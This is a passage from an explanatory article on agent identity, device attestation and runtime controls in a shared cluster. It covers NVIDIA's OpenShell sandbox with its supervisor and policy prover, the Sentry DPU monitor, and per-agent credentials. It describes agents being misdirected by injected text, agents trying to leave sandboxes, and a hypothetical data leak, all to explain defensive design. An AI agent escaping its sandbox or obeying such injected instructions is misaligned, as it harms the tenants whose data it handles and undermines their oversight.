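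Requiring two signatures out of three would be a compromise that keeps a single refusal from excluding a device and a single stolen key from admitting one. It works only if three independent parties can vouch for the same device. Apple can require two roots for its servers in Google's data centres because those servers contain security components from several companies. A lone accelerator usually has one maker, and a competitor can't certify a key it didn't install.

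A public register makes misuse harder to hide. If a vendor removed a tenant's chips from an append-only register, everyone could see the removal and ask for a reason. But the file store can still refuse a listed device. Someone also has to decide what evidence an entry requires, because without such a rule, an open register would fill up with identities that one operator controls.

The OpenID Foundation expects large organisations to run their own roots and smaller ones to adopt a root from a provider whose practices suit them. That would spread control more widely than a single global root would. A small company would still depend on its provider, and services that accepted only the largest providers could concentrate control again. An appeals process would help in any of these arrangements, because a vendor can exclude a legitimate machine by mistake or on purpose.

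### NVIDIA's agent safety platform

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines checks on an agent's identity with limits on what it can do while running. Its two main parts are OpenShell, open-source software that runs agents in sandboxes (isolated environments with restricted access), and Sentry, a monitoring system on a separate chip.

If tenant B ran its indexer in OpenShell, a request to the file store would go through these steps, according to NVIDIA's product page and its documentation:

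1. Tenant B writes a policy. OpenShell denies any access that the policy doesn't grant.
2. OpenShell starts the indexer in a sandbox. The limits on files and processes are fixed from then on, but tenant B can change the network rules and revoke credentials while the agent runs.
3. The indexer receives a placeholder instead of a real credential.
4. It sends its request. The only route out is through a supervisor, a program outside the agent's workload.
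5. The supervisor checks the destination and, for some protocols, the action. It can allow a read and block a write to the same service.
6. If the request passes, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real credential and forwards the request.

The checks run outside the agent, so text that misdirects the model can't switch them off. This addresses the weakness in the coding-agent exploits, where the safeguards ran inside the agent.

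OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check a proposed policy against the operator's boundaries. It either proves that the policy's permissions stay within those boundaries or produces a specific action that falls outside them. The proof covers the permissions as OpenShell models them and can't establish that tenant B chose sensible boundaries.

Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU) that handles networking and security separately from the server's main processor. NVIDIA says the DPU can keep monitoring and enforcing rules even if an attacker controls the server. In the company's reference design, the DPU sits between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). Sentry inspects requests and responses there, verifies the agent's identity and applies the access rules.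 NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its sandbox.

These descriptions come from the maker, not from independent tests. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that the millisecond claim came with little detail. Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect unwanted behaviour, which depends on the operator's rules and how well the system recognises a problem.

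The platform also can't ensure that an agent has the right goals. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for 'pacing,' a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) points out that the platform limits what an agent can do but doesn't by itself prevent mistakes or deception. In the price-list example, a policy that let the indexer read every file and post to suppliers would allow the leak. Keeping the price list out of the indexer's sandbox would prevent it, whatever the supplier's document contained.

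Sentry has to read an agent's traffic to inspect it, so a tenant using confidential mode to hide data from a shared cluster's owner would have to trust another device with that data. Sentry also concentrates control, because a tenant that already relies on NVIDIA to certify its GPUs would rely on the same company to monitor its agents. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, but HotHardware reports that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's servers. The outlet attributes the absence of AMD, Google, Intel, OpenAI and Meta from the list of partners to competition over AI chips.

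### The case for requiring identities anyway

The reasons to require agent identities hold even if the agents aren't trustworthy. They are strongest if some agents will make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions, because the owner then has to find the agent responsible, stop it and limit the effects of what it did.

The OpenID Foundation calls separate identities for agents its most important recommendation, partly because rate limits and fraud detection are designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with fairly consistent behaviour. Suppose tenant B's twelve agents each read 50 files a minute, and an attacker redirects one of them to read 500. If the agents share a key, the file store's records show only an increase from 600 to 1,050 reads a minute, which could be ordinary heavy use. With separate identities, the records show one agent's reads rising tenfold while the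 other eleven agents' reads stay the same.

An administrator who can revoke one agent's credential is also more likely to act quickly. If investigating one agent meant stopping all twelve, they might wait for more evidence. The log shows which files the agent opened, so tenant B knows what may have leaked and which passwords to replace.

Separate identities also make narrow, short-lived permissions practical. The OpenID Foundation's members have found agents using tokens that last four months, but the group recommends tokens that last minutes for most tasks. A thief could use a four-month token for roughly 35,000 times as long as a five-minute one. If each of the twelve agents can open only its own twelfth of the files, an attacker who misdirects one agent reaches a twelfth of the files that a shared key would expose.

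In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation noted that direct access to most language-model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys. A company that wanted to keep those keys away from its agents had to put a gateway between the agents and the service.

How much identity to require should depend on the setting. In the example cluster, three companies with contracts share expensive machines, so giving each agent a lasting name reduces privacy only slightly and makes faults much easier to trace. A public website visited by people's personal agents has less reason to require a lasting name. A pseudonym that works only at that site would let it block an abusive agent without learning which other sites the agent has visited.
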